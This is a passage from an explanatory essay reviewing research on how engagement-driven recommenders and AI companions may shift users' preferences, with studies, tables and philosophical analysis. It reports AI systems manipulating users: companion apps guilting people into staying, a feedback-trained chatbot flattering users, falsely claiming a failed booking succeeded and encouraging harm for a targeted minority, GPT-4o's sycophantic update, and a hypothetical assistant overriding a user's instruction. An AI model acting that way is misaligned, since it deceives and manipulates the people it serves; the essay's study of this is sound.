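They measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly across items and approaches 1 when a few items dominate. A shopper who has bought coffee and three other products once each scores 0. If she buys coffee four more times, her score rises to 0.375.

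At the end of the two years, Last.fm users with higher adoption rates spread their listening much more evenly. On Amazon, the gain in individual diversity was mild and was not consistent across recommenders. Collective diversity on Amazon generally fell as adoption rose. Under one recommender, SpectralCF, the collective Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did. Collective diversity on Last.fm changed little. The paradox therefore appeared most clearly on Amazon, and only in a comparison between adoption rates.

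Barlacchi and colleagues then tracked individual diversity over time at each adoption rate and found that it fell month after month on both services. They conclude that the apparent gain is illusory because the feedback loop narrows what people consume over time. But diversity fell at every adoption rate, including zero, where nobody followed a recommendation. Part of the decline must therefore have another cause, probably the simulated users' habit of returning to familiar items. The difference between adoption rates is better evidence of the recommender's effect, and individual diversity was higher at higher adoption rates.

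The measure also captures how evenly people spread their consumption, not how widely. It counts only items that a person has consumed at least once, so a listener who plays a single artist scores 0, which means perfectly even consumption. Barlacchi and colleagues make a similar point about SpectralCF on Last.fm, where listening became more even because users redistributed their attention among artists they already played. The simulated users' own choices depend on popularity and past consumption, so the study shows how consumption could narrow, but not whether anyone's tastes would.

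### Audits with automated accounts

In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) simulated viewers who moved through YouTube by clicking on recommendations, and found that these paths could lead to more extreme channels. They also found that many people who commented on extreme videos had earlier commented on milder ones. Unlike real users, the simulated viewers only followed recommendations, and these weren't personalised because the viewers had no viewing history. The commenters could have found the extreme channels without recommendations.

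In a 2024 audit, Hosseinmardi and colleagues had automated accounts watch the videos that a real person had watched, so that YouTube would treat them as that person. Some accounts then kept to the person's actual viewing, while others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. On average, the accounts that followed the recommendations watched less partisan content than the real people had. The difference was largest for people who watched the most partisan content. When accounts switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside the video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos, and the home page changed more slowly.

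This is good evidence that YouTube's recommender, after the company changed it in 2019, was not pushing heavy viewers of partisan videos further in that direction. It is weaker evidence of how those viewers came to want the videos because, as with the model of Netflix viewing, earlier recommendations may have shaped the watch histories that the accounts copied.

### Emotional use of ChatGPT

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab analysed over 3 million ChatGPT conversations. They had a language model, rather than people, read the conversations and look for 25 signs of emotional involvement, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling the user by a pet name.

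They concentrated on heavy users of voice conversations. Anyone who was among the 1,000 heaviest users on a given day joined the group and stayed in it. Of these, about 6,000 held at least four-fifths of their conversations in English. Most of the signs were rare or absent among most of these users, often appearing in less than 1 per cent of their conversations. Only the top tenth showed the signs regularly, a few of them in more than half of their conversations, so an average over all users would hide this group.

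The researchers also followed users who had been active on at least 14 days. For most people, signs of emotional involvement stayed level or became less frequent, but for a minority they became more frequent. Phang and colleagues say they lack the information to tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as a life event, caused the increase. The decreases are also hard to interpret because people entered the group on an unusually heavy day, so some of them would probably have used ChatGPT less intensely afterwards regardless of its effect on them.

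Usage records can be misleading about whether voice conversations make people more emotionally involved. In a separate set of 398,707 conversations, most signs of emotional involvement were three to ten times as common in voice as in text. But in their four-week randomised trial, the researchers found no clear evidence that voice caused this difference. They conclude that people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice.

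The survey accompanying the analysis drew 4,076 replies, 1,743 from heavy users and 2,333 from a random sample of voice users. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did. The survey was a pop-up that people could ignore, and it appeared only on the website. The voice feature was at first available only on phones, so the people most attached to talking to ChatGPT may never have seen the survey.

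### People who already have a companion

In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 existing users of Replika or Character.ai about their companions. They then invited 139 who had shared long chat histories to talk to a new, plain chatbot once a week for four weeks. It ran on GPT-4.1, remembered earlier sessions and had instructions only to listen and reply briefly.

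In the first week, people rated the new chatbot much like their own companion on many of the 22 measures, which included how capable it seemed and how attached they felt. The gap widened on 16 measures in the second week, then narrowed from the third. Hwang and colleagues conclude that people can develop a similar relationship with a plain chatbot within a month. But nine measures still differed significantly in week four. The new chatbot scored 0.81 points lower on a seven-point scale of how close and irreplaceable the relationship felt.

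People's ratings of their own companion strongly predicted their ratings of the new one. A lasting disposition may have shaped both ratings, or people may have learned from their own companion how to treat the new one. The gap may also have narrowed because people dropped out. Of the 110 people who completed the first week, 26 had dropped out by the last. If those who disliked the new chatbot left, its ratings could have risen without anyone becoming fonder of it.

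Hwang and colleagues also used the survey to test a sequence in which people see a companion as capable, come to feel they have a relationship with it, confide in it more, and then become attached. When they swapped the two middle steps, about half of the statistical paths remained significant. Because the survey was taken at one time, it is weak evidence about which step came first.

Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analysed an existing survey of 467 people in the United States and Britain who used AI for social purposes. Three-quarters of them named a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT as their companion. A statistical method sorted them into five groups by how closely they were involved with it:

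| Group | Share of users | Feeling of closeness and care (1–7) | Loneliness (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 2.67 | 4.05 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 4.29 | 3.92 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 5.10 | 3.39 |
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 6.00 | 2.63 |

The groups account for 34 per cent of the variation in feelings of closeness and care, but only 4 per cent of the variation in loneliness. The first link is partly due to overlapping questions, because the survey asked how much talking to the AI affected those feelings, and Sahandi and Banks had used similar questions to group people.

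The most bonded users were the least lonely. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that heavy users of ChatGPT were lonelier, because someone can feel close to a companion without spending much time on it. Weekly hours had no significant link with loneliness in this survey. The most bonded group contains only about 30 people, and a single survey can't show whether their companions made them less lonely or whether people with a full social life bond more easily with a companion.

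The studies also differ in whom they reached and how many people they lost:

| Study | People reached | People who stayed or were analysed |
|---|---|---|
| Phang and colleagues, usage records | Heaviest voice users | About 6,000, mostly using English |
| Phang and colleagues, trial | 2,539 recruited | 981 completed (39%) |
| Hwang and colleagues, survey | 320 recruited | 303 analysed (95%) |
| Hwang and colleagues, four-week study | 139 invited | 110 in week one (79%), 84 in week four (60%) |
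| Sahandi and Banks | 467 in the original survey | 447 for loneliness, 448 for closeness and care |

### Saying goodbye to a companion

User surveys reveal little about what companion apps do to keep users from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells across six popular companion apps. The apps answered roughly four in ten of these farewells with a message that emotionally pressured the user to stay. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving, some hinted at something they would miss, and in some the companion role-played holding them back. One of the six apps, designed for wellbeing, sent no such messages.

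The audit doesn't show why the apps replied as they did. A company might have written such replies deliberately, or trained its model on conversations that lasted longer. A model could also have learned clinging farewells from romantic fiction, even if nothing in its training rewarded longer chats. The five apps' behaviour is consistent with optimising for engagement, but only records of how the companies trained their models could confirm it.

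In follow-up experiments, the same kinds of message kept people chatting up to 14 times as long after they had said goodbye. They stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The extra minutes would raise an engagement score, but they are poor evidence that anyone wanted the companion more. The messages also made people more inclined to stop using the app.

### When Replika changed

In February 2023, Replika's developer, Luka, removed erotic role-play from the app, so companions that many users had been treating as romantic partners began refusing it. Italy's data-protection authority had ordered Luka that month to stop processing Italian users' data. In March, Luka restored the feature to people who had joined before February.

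This was a natural experiment, because an outside event changed everyone's companion at about the same time, whatever was happening in their own lives. A rise in distress just after the change is therefore unlikely to come from unrelated personal crises. *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), also by De Freitas and colleagues, compared users' Reddit posts from before and after the change. Users wrote that their companion was no longer the same individual. They mourned the loss and valued the new version less.

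The reaction is strong evidence that some people had become attached to a particular companion, and not only to the service it provided. This fits Hwang and colleagues' finding that a new chatbot caught up with people's own companions on many measures but not on how irreplaceable it felt. Some of the anger may have come from losing a paid feature, but that alone probably doesn't explain why people mourned.

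The event shows much less about how the attachment arose. Luka removed the feature for everyone, so there was no comparison group, and nobody had recorded what these users wanted before they joined. They may have arrived wanting a partner, or come to want one through months of conversation. The people who posted on Reddit were probably among the most upset, so their posts can't show what share of Replika's users grieved.

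### Courts, regulators and company papers

Legal proceedings can establish what happened to one person in more detail than a survey can. In 2022 a coroner in London concluded that Molly Russell, aged 14, had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. He found that platforms' algorithms had selected some of this content and shown it to her without her asking for it. In her last six months she saved, liked or shared about 16,300 items on Instagram, about 2,100 of which concerned suicide, self-harm or depression.

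The coroner found that recommended content contributed to her death, but didn't have to decide whether the recommendations had given her an interest in such material or responded to one that came from her illness. One death also doesn't show how often this happens, because inquests examine people who have died, not the far larger number who saw similar posts and came to no harm.

A regulator's findings are also limited to whether a company broke the law. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the developer of Replika, €5 million after finding that it had lacked a legal basis for processing users' data and had not checked their ages adequately. Those findings don't establish that Replika changed what its users wanted.

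Lawsuits over companions have produced more allegations than findings. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google, alleging that a chatbot had drawn her 14-year-old son into a harmful relationship that contributed to his suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would support a claim, so the ruling did not establish what caused his death. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. Chat logs can prove what a chatbot wrote, but we can only infer what the user would have done without it.

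Internal papers are most useful for showing what a company knew. In 2020 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on a 2016 Facebook presentation in which a company researcher attributed 64 per cent of joins to extremist groups to Facebook's recommendation tools. The presentation shows that someone inside the company had identified the problem and told colleagues. The figure has the same weakness as the documentary log, because it counts everyone who joined through a recommendation, including any who would have searched for the group the following week anyway.

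Companies can also measure how common emotional attachment is among their users, which can't be done from a court case. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, or about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it was reporting at the time. OpenAI chose the definition and ran the count itself, and it cautioned that such conversations are hard to measure because they are so rare. The estimate doesn't separate people who became attached through using ChatGPT from people who came to it looking for someone to be attached to.

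## Engagement compared with other objectives

A system's objective has to be something its developer can measure. The usual measures differ in how soon the developer can observe them, and each would rise if the user changed in a particular way.

| Objective | Signal | When it arrives | Change in the user that would raise the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next click | A click, or a reply to the last message | Within seconds | More impulsive clicking |
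| Long-term use | Return visits, total time, closed accounts | Weeks or months | A stronger habit, or fewer other things to do |
| Stated satisfaction | Stars, thumbs up, survey answers | Seconds to days, from those who answer | Lower standards, or a taste for whatever the system supplies |
| Skill gained | Tests without help | Days to months | More skill, or more practice at that kind of test |
| Later wellbeing | Repeated surveys of mood or loneliness | Months | A better life, or lower expectations of one |

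Early signals are much more plentiful than late ones. A video app collects millions of clicks an hour, whereas a wellbeing survey might bring in a few thousand answers six months later. By then, nobody can tell which of ten thousand recommendations affected a user's wellbeing. Developers therefore tend to train on an early signal and hope that it is a good proxy for a later one.

The last column lists changes in the user that would improve the system's score on each objective, whether or not the system plans far enough ahead to pursue them. When the objective is skill, the whole purpose is to change the user, so the only worry is that she might change in the wrong way.

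### A user in two minds

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) ask what happens when a company sincerely wants its users to be happy but can observe only how long they stay. They compare the company to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it. The host cannot tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the crisps or was hoping somebody would take them away.

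Their user has an impulsive side, which reacts to whatever is in front of it, and a considered side, which looks ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the considered side's wishes as what the person really wants. Four numbers describe her time on a video app:

- v is the average value to her of a video she wants to watch.
- W is the value of what she would otherwise do in that time.
- q is the chance, after each video, that she still wants another.
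- p is the chance that a video hooks her impulsive side, so that she watches the next one without deciding to. They call this the content's moreishness.

A session has two phases. In the first she is getting something out of the videos, and it lasts 1/(1 − q) videos on average. In the second she has had enough but keeps watching until a video fails to hook her, which takes another p/(1 − p) videos. Those extra videos give her nothing and cost her W each. The expected length of the session and its expected net value are therefore

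T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Her considered side decides whether to open the app at all, and does so only if S is at least zero.

Suppose q is 0.8, v is 2 and W is 1. With no moreishness, she watches five videos and gains 1 from each, so the session is worth 5. If p rises to 0.75, she watches three more videos that she doesn't want, which makes the session 60 per cent longer but reduces its value by 60 per cent. The third column below gives further results for this case. In the last column, more moreish videos are also better, with v rising by 0.08 for every 0.1 added to p.

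| Moreishness (p) | Videos per session | Net value, same quality | Net value, quality rises too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 0.875 | 12 | She stops using the app | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 14 | She stops using the app | She stops using the app |

If quality stays the same, a company that maximises session length will raise p to about 0.83, where she watches ten videos and gets no net value from them. If p goes slightly higher, she quits altogether, and the company loses its most engaged user without warning. If quality rises with p, the best value for p is 0.5, so making the videos as easy as possible to stop watching would also be a mistake.

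Content that isn't moreish can also hold users for longer without serving them better. A long series of instructional videos may hold someone without appealing to her impulses, even though one short video would have served her better. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the content that maximises time is strictly worse for the user than the content that maximises value, the time-maximising content is either more moreish or keeps her interested for longer at a lower value per item. When no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising time comes close to maximising value.

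Surveys could show which case a company is in, but they are easy to misread. In the example with p at 0.75, the formulas give an average value of about 5 for sessions of twenty videos and about 2 for sessions of ten. A company comparing long sessions with short ones would conclude that longer is better, because the viewer usually had more she wanted to watch on her long evenings. But the change that lengthened her sessions cut the average value of her sessions from 5 to 2. The company would have to compare satisfaction before and after the change, or between two randomly assigned versions.

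Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the user's tastes never change, and they leave habit formation to later work. Their model therefore explains how engagement can differ from what a person wants, but it can't show whether engagement changes what that person wants.

### What Twitter's ranking amplified

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) looked for this gap on Twitter, now X. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also retrieved the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

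The algorithm maximised predicted engagement. By April 2023 it combined predictions of ten behaviours, such as retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The differences from the chronological feed, in standard deviations, were:

| | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
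| Reader wanted to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The political tweets the engagement-based algorithm chose were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 SD each. They made readers feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 SD, and slightly better about their own side.

Users slightly preferred the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. It also made readers feel more of all four emotions the survey covered, including happiness. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, because they reasoned that a company testing for return visits would end up with a pleasant feed.

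The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see, out of the same pool of about twenty per person. These tweets were happier, less partisan, and less angry, sad and anxious than those Twitter's algorithm selected. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. The feed contained less hostility towards the reader's own side than the algorithm's selection did, but about as much towards opponents. Its effect on how readers felt about either side did not differ significantly from the algorithm's. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those without hostility, the feed became much less hostile and no more one-sided.

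Nobody used this third feed. The researchers inferred its effects by averaging people's reactions to single tweets, and half of the pool had come from the engagement algorithm. The feed's higher ratings are not evidence in its favour, because the ratings determined which tweets went into it. The ratings also may not purely reflect considered wishes, because some people tell researchers they don't want angry tweets but still read them. The audit covered a single point in time, so it can't show whether months of either ranking would have changed which tweets people wanted.

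### Paying for a better algorithm

If engagement ranking serves people badly, one remedy is to let them choose a different algorithm. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tested whether people can tell a good algorithm from a bad one. Schleef used lotteries instead of products because a researcher can work out what a lottery is worth to someone from that person's attitude to risk.

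Each participant first stated the smallest sure payment she would prefer to an even chance of $10 or nothing. An algorithm then ranked 20 lotteries, with prizes of $10, $5 or nothing, and displayed the top ten. One version ranked them by their value to her. The other ranked them by that value minus the lottery's average cost to the platform, with both scaled from 0 to 1.

Suppose a user would swap the even chance of $10 for a sure $2.50. On this scale, a certain $5 is worth about 0.71 to her and costs the platform 0.50, while an even chance of $10 or $5 is worth 0.85 and costs 0.75. The first algorithm ranks the lottery higher because 0.85 is more than 0.71. The platform's version ranks the certain $5 higher because it subtracts the cost, which leaves 0.21 for the $5 and 0.10 for the lottery. Both algorithms account for her dislike of risk, but the platform's version uses it to find cheaper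 options that she will accept.

The 284 people analysed made ten choices with each algorithm, in random order, knowing only that one was "Algorithm 1" and the other "Algorithm 2". They chose lotteries worth an average of 70 cents less with the platform's version than with the other. They took the top item 21 per cent of the time with the platform's version and 45 per cent with the other, so they adjusted to the worse ranking. They spent about 18 seconds on each choice with both versions.

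Schleef then gave each participant a dollar, which they could keep or spend on improving their chance of getting a particular algorithm for the last ten rounds. On average they spent 14 cents on the better algorithm, enough to raise its chance from 50 to 57 per cent. But the amount they spent was almost unrelated to how much they had gained from it. Their gain, the time they saved and the order of the algorithms together explained about 3 per cent of the differences in spending.

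The price of securing the better algorithm weakens this result. Everyone already had an even chance of getting it for free, so spending the whole dollar raised that chance from 50 to 100 per cent. This was worthwhile only if the better algorithm was worth over $2 more than the other, which it never was, so everyone did best financially by keeping the money. People might judge more carefully when more is at stake. Schleef optimised known quantities and inferred only the participants' attitude to risk, from a single answer. The platform's goal was to save money, so the experiment is evidence about whether users notice a misaligned objective, not about engagement itself.

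### Chatbots chosen for keeping people talking

Companies rarely publish what they train their AI companions to maximise, but Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters, has. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe its method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. The chatbot drafts four replies to each message, a second, smaller model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. This method leaves the chatbot itself unchanged.

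The company trained the scoring model on records of earlier conversations, and tried several ways of marking a reply as good. One was that the user carried on talking. Another was that she did not press the button that asks for a different reply. Irvine and colleagues gave new users one of three scoring models, or none, and followed them for 30 days. Compared with no scoring, the changes were:

| A good reply was one after which the user | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
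|---|---|---|
| Carried on talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Did not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Did both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The signal that best predicted long conversations was not the best at bringing people back. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, staying in a conversation can be an impulse, while returning the next day is more of a decision, so it makes sense that avoiding replies people rejected did more for retention. But each of the two retention figures has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so part of the gap could be due to chance. All the figures are relative, so a 30 per cent rise could mean that 13 users in a hundred were still active instead of 10. The paper also has an "X" in place of some of its numbers, which suggests it may not have been checked carefully.

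Chai also tried training on star ratings, a measure of stated satisfaction. The app asked users to rate 5 per cent of replies, and 84 per cent of the ratings were the maximum of four stars. Scoring models with a target of at least two or three stars lengthened conversations by 9 or 10 per cent, while one with a target of four stars made no detectable difference. Ratings this high give a model little information except about which replies annoy people.

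The company optimised predicted behaviour and inferred enjoyment from it, assuming that captivated people talk for longer and come back. It did not measure wellbeing, or whether anyone's desire for companionship had changed. Conversation length also depends on things that have little to do with captivation. For example, adding a one-second delay to replies shortened conversations by 3 per cent.

The first of the three labels could lead to clinging farewells without anyone planning them. In its simplest form, the label counts the last reply in every conversation as a failure because the user didn't answer it. A kind "good night" gets the same mark as an insult that ends the conversation, while a reply that coaxes out one more message counts as a success. This is only a possible explanation, because Irvine and colleagues don't report how their chatbots handled goodbyes.

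### Training on approval

Ratings seem safer than time spent, because the user has to express an opinion. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a chatbot learns when its objective is thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers repeatedly retrained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on conversations that simulated users, played by other language models, had rated well or badly.

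The chatbot's behaviour was almost entirely harmless at first, but it learned a different way to earn approval in each of four settings. When users asked political questions, it agreed with whatever view they seemed to hold. When its booking tool failed, it claimed the booking had gone through, which the user couldn't check. In therapy-style conversations, it encouraged drug use or theft if the user wanted encouragement.

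The fourth setting comes closest to changing the user. People were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic because smoking for the first time rarely improves someone's opinion of a chatbot within minutes. Still, the chatbot in this setting got better ratings by changing what users did, while the political chatbot got them by telling users what they already wanted to hear.

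Most real users presumably wouldn't reward a therapy chatbot for recommending theft, so the researchers ran the therapy setting again with only 2 per cent of users who would. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving the other 98 per cent sound advice. The harmful responses would hardly affect an average over all users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

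Two remedies had limited success. Adding examples of safe behaviour improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking case, it stopped the chatbot from lying about the booking, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of their trips.

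The chatbot did all this in conversations only one or two exchanges long. It optimised the approval of simulated people, and a language model judged most of the harm. The simulations show that a chatbot can learn through training to find and exploit a small group of users who reward bad advice. They provide no evidence about how large that group is among real users, or how users' wants would change over months.

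OpenAI ran into the same problem by accident. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become markedly more flattering. In May, the company said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the results of standard evaluations and a small user trial looked good. OpenAI did not test specifically for flattery before release.

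OpenAI knew it had optimised the update for a mixture of signals, including user approval. It concluded that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem, but it published no comparison with the same update trained without them. The case shows that a short trial and a sample of satisfied users can both mislead. It isn't evidence about lasting preferences, because OpenAI withdrew the update within days and reported no measurement of what its users wanted afterwards.

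### Whether people leave what they dislike

Defenders of engagement as an objective can reply that nobody has to use these products. People who dislike an app will leave it, so a company that wants them back next month has to give them something they value. This argument has some merit. Chai's users returned more often when the chatbot avoided replies they would have rejected, and a company whose recommender counts return visits has a reason to avoid clickbait.

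But the threat of leaving sets only a minimum on what a session is worth to the user. In the video example, she stays whether her session is worth 5 or almost nothing, because either is better than the alternative. A better competing app would raise W and therefore the minimum, but switching is harder when users can't take their friends, followed accounts or a companion's memories with them.

People also leave at different points. If another user of the same video app has a better alternative, worth 1.5 instead of 1, she quits when the app adds two unwanted videos to her session, while the first user tolerates five. As the app becomes more moreish, the users who remain are those with the worst alternatives. Their average session keeps growing, which looks like success. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest that companies track the number of users alongside the length of their visits,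 since longer sessions combined with fewer users are a warning sign.

The reply also assumes that people can judge what a product does for them. Schleef's participants had used both algorithms minutes earlier, yet what they paid still bore little relation to what they had gained. A bigger problem is that leaving can't reveal a changed preference. Someone whose tastes have moved towards what an app supplies has less reason to leave, so her staying could mean either that the app already suited her or that it changed her tastes to match what it supplies.

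### Satisfaction after a change

Asking people directly doesn't remove that difficulty. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But the developer trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables. The assistant therefore reassures her and orders the fast food. Alice ends up content and sincerely gives it a high rating.

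Ratings can also rise without a change as deep as Alice's. People gave songs and films more stars after seeing a high predicted rating, and they rated flattering advice as better advice. A company that optimized for survey answers instead of time spent would avoid some of the problems of content that keeps people wanting more, but it would face these rating problems instead. Collecting ratings over several weeks might help with flattery, since warm chatbots lost much of their appeal within a month. It would not help with Alice's case, because she stays satisfied.

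None of these studies tested for such a change by randomly assigning people to systems with different objectives and then offering everyone the same choice. Milli and colleagues compared two rankings, but nobody used the second one over time. Chai compared several training signals but measured only usage. Schleef came closest, because each participant used only one of the two algorithms, assigned at random, for the first ten rounds. But the experiment measured attitudes to risk only once, at the start. Repeating that question after the tenth round would have shown whether the two objectives had left people with different preferences.

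## When a changed preference is a harm

Teachers try to change what their pupils want, and a good one may get a bored fourteen-year-old reading novels on Saturdays. Friends, films and music also change people's tastes all the time without anyone calling it a harm. Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that influence may be the main reason to build a tutoring program or a therapy chatbot. Changing someone's preferences is therefore a harm only if something else is wrong with the change, and there is no agreement about what that is.

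An invented case shows where the proposals differ. Nadia has four close friends. After a break-up she starts using a companion app on evenings when none of them is free. A year later she talks to it for two hours a night and sees her friends once a month. On an evening when she could do either, she would now choose the companion, whereas a year ago she would have chosen her friends. She says she is content. Suppose also that the app caused the change, although no experiment could establish that for one person.

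### Nadia before and after

A year ago, Nadia would have been dismayed by this change in her preferences, and perhaps that is enough to make it a harm. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar view, the present-aim theory, on which a person acts rationally by following the aims she has now, without giving special weight to aims she will have later. On this theory, Nadia had good reason to avoid the app last year. But Parfit also observed that people always evaluate a life from some particular moment in it, and it isn't obvious why the aims Nadia had then should decide how she spends her evenings now. Letting the earlier self veto changes would also rule out many good ones, including the fourteen-year-old's, since he might have been just as dismayed to learn how he would later spend his Saturdays.

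Paul and Sunstein, whom Carroll and colleagues discuss, rely on the later self's judgment instead. They were writing about nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything, and they hold that a nudge is legitimate if people judge themselves better off after it. Nadia's change passes this test because she judges herself better off. Pettigrew objects that an illegitimate nudge can produce its own approval, and suggests that people should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. Nadia's change fails this stricter test because her earlier and later selves disagree, but the fourteen-year-old's change fails it too.

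The problem with trusting the later self predates recommenders. Elster's *Sour Grapes* discusses the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes only because he can't have them, but if justice consists in satisfying people's wants, he has lost nothing. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* defines adaptive preferences as those people form in response to their circumstances, typically by scaling back their desires to what seems possible.

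Elster makes two objections to the idea that satisfying desires is always right. First, if people's wants adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them, so the idea would give no basis for choosing among policies. Second, it seems intuitively wrong to treat an adapted desire as enough to justify a policy. Both objections apply to Alice's assistant, which kept her satisfied by soothing her worries about her health.

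Nadia's case differs somewhat from the fox's, because she could still see her friends when she began to prefer the app. The app made an alternative to seeing them more attractive, whereas the fox belittled grapes he couldn't reach. But if her friends stop inviting her and she then decides that friendship was never worth the trouble, part of her preference is sour grapes.

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum look beyond what people say they want. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy. She relies instead on a list of central capabilities, the things a person should be able to do and be, whether or not they choose to. The list includes forming relationships with other people. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, adaptive preferences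 are also a common reason for rejecting happiness as a measure of wellbeing.

On this approach, what matters is whether Nadia could still have friends if she wanted them. She has kept that capability if her friends would welcome her back and she prefers to stay in. But if the friendships have lapsed and she is out of the habit of making new ones, she has lost something even though she is content. The drawback is that somebody else has to write the list of capabilities. An adult may have good reasons for living with very little company, and a policy that overrode them for her own good would need a strong defence.

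### What would have happened anyway, and what she would approve

Comparing Nadia with how she would have been without the app shows whether the app changed her. Carroll and colleagues made a similar comparison for recommenders in 2022. But this kind of comparison doesn't show whether the change is a harm. Without the app, Nadia might have gone back to her friends, or she might have spent her evenings alone with the television. People can develop sour grapes without the system too, as when someone moves to a town with nobody her age and concludes that she never liked going out.

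Another approach is to ask what Nadia would want if she knew how her preference had formed and had time to think about it. Elster contrasts the fox, whose preference changes through a process he neither chooses nor notices, with a Buddhist who deliberately trains himself to want less. The fox would probably scorn the grapes less if he noticed that his scorn began when he failed to reach them, while the Buddhist knows where his indifference came from and approves of it.

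Nadia could get into roughly the Buddhist's position by reading an account of how the app chose its replies, spending two weeks without it and seeing her friends a few times. If she still preferred the companion, there would be less reason to call the change a harm. But she would be reflecting with values that a year of conversations had helped form. The philosopher Roderick Firth described an ideal observer who would escape such limits, but he required that the observer know everything, and nobody can consult such a person. Nadia's approval on reflection is therefore good evidence that the change was not a harm, but not proof.

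We can also judge the app's method and leave the outcome aside. If the app made Nadia feel guilty when she said good night, as De Freitas and colleagues found some companions doing, or messaged her at the hours when she was loneliest, it did something wrong whichever Nadia is right about her evenings. This standard applies equally to people and software, since a friend who did these things would also be at fault. But it doesn't cover every loss. A companion that never lied or pressed her to stay could still replace her friends because it is always awake and never needs a favour in return. By this standard it would have done nothing wrong, however isolated she became.

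An exploitative method is grounds for blaming the company, while a lost capability is a cost to Nadia even if nobody is to blame. The case for calling her change a harm is strongest if she would reject it on reflection and the app exploited her loneliness to cause it. Her earlier self's dismay is weaker evidence, but it is a reason to investigate the other considerations.

### Eight ways to score a changing person

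A developer who wants a system to respect changing preferences has to turn one of these standards into something the system can maximise. Carroll and colleagues compared eight attempts to do this, which they call notions of alignment. They used the same framework of changing reward functions that they applied to Bob and the conspiracy theories.

Four of the eight score the system's actions by the views a person holds at some point. *Real-time reward* scores each step by the view she holds at that step, then adds up the scores. *Myopic reward* does the same but looks only one step ahead. *Initial reward* scores every step by the view she started with, and *final reward* by the view she ends with.

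Two more rewards depend on how her views would develop if the system did nothing. *Natural shifts reward* scores each step by the views she would have had at that step without the system. *Constrained real-time reward* uses her actual views but doesn't let the system change how they develop.

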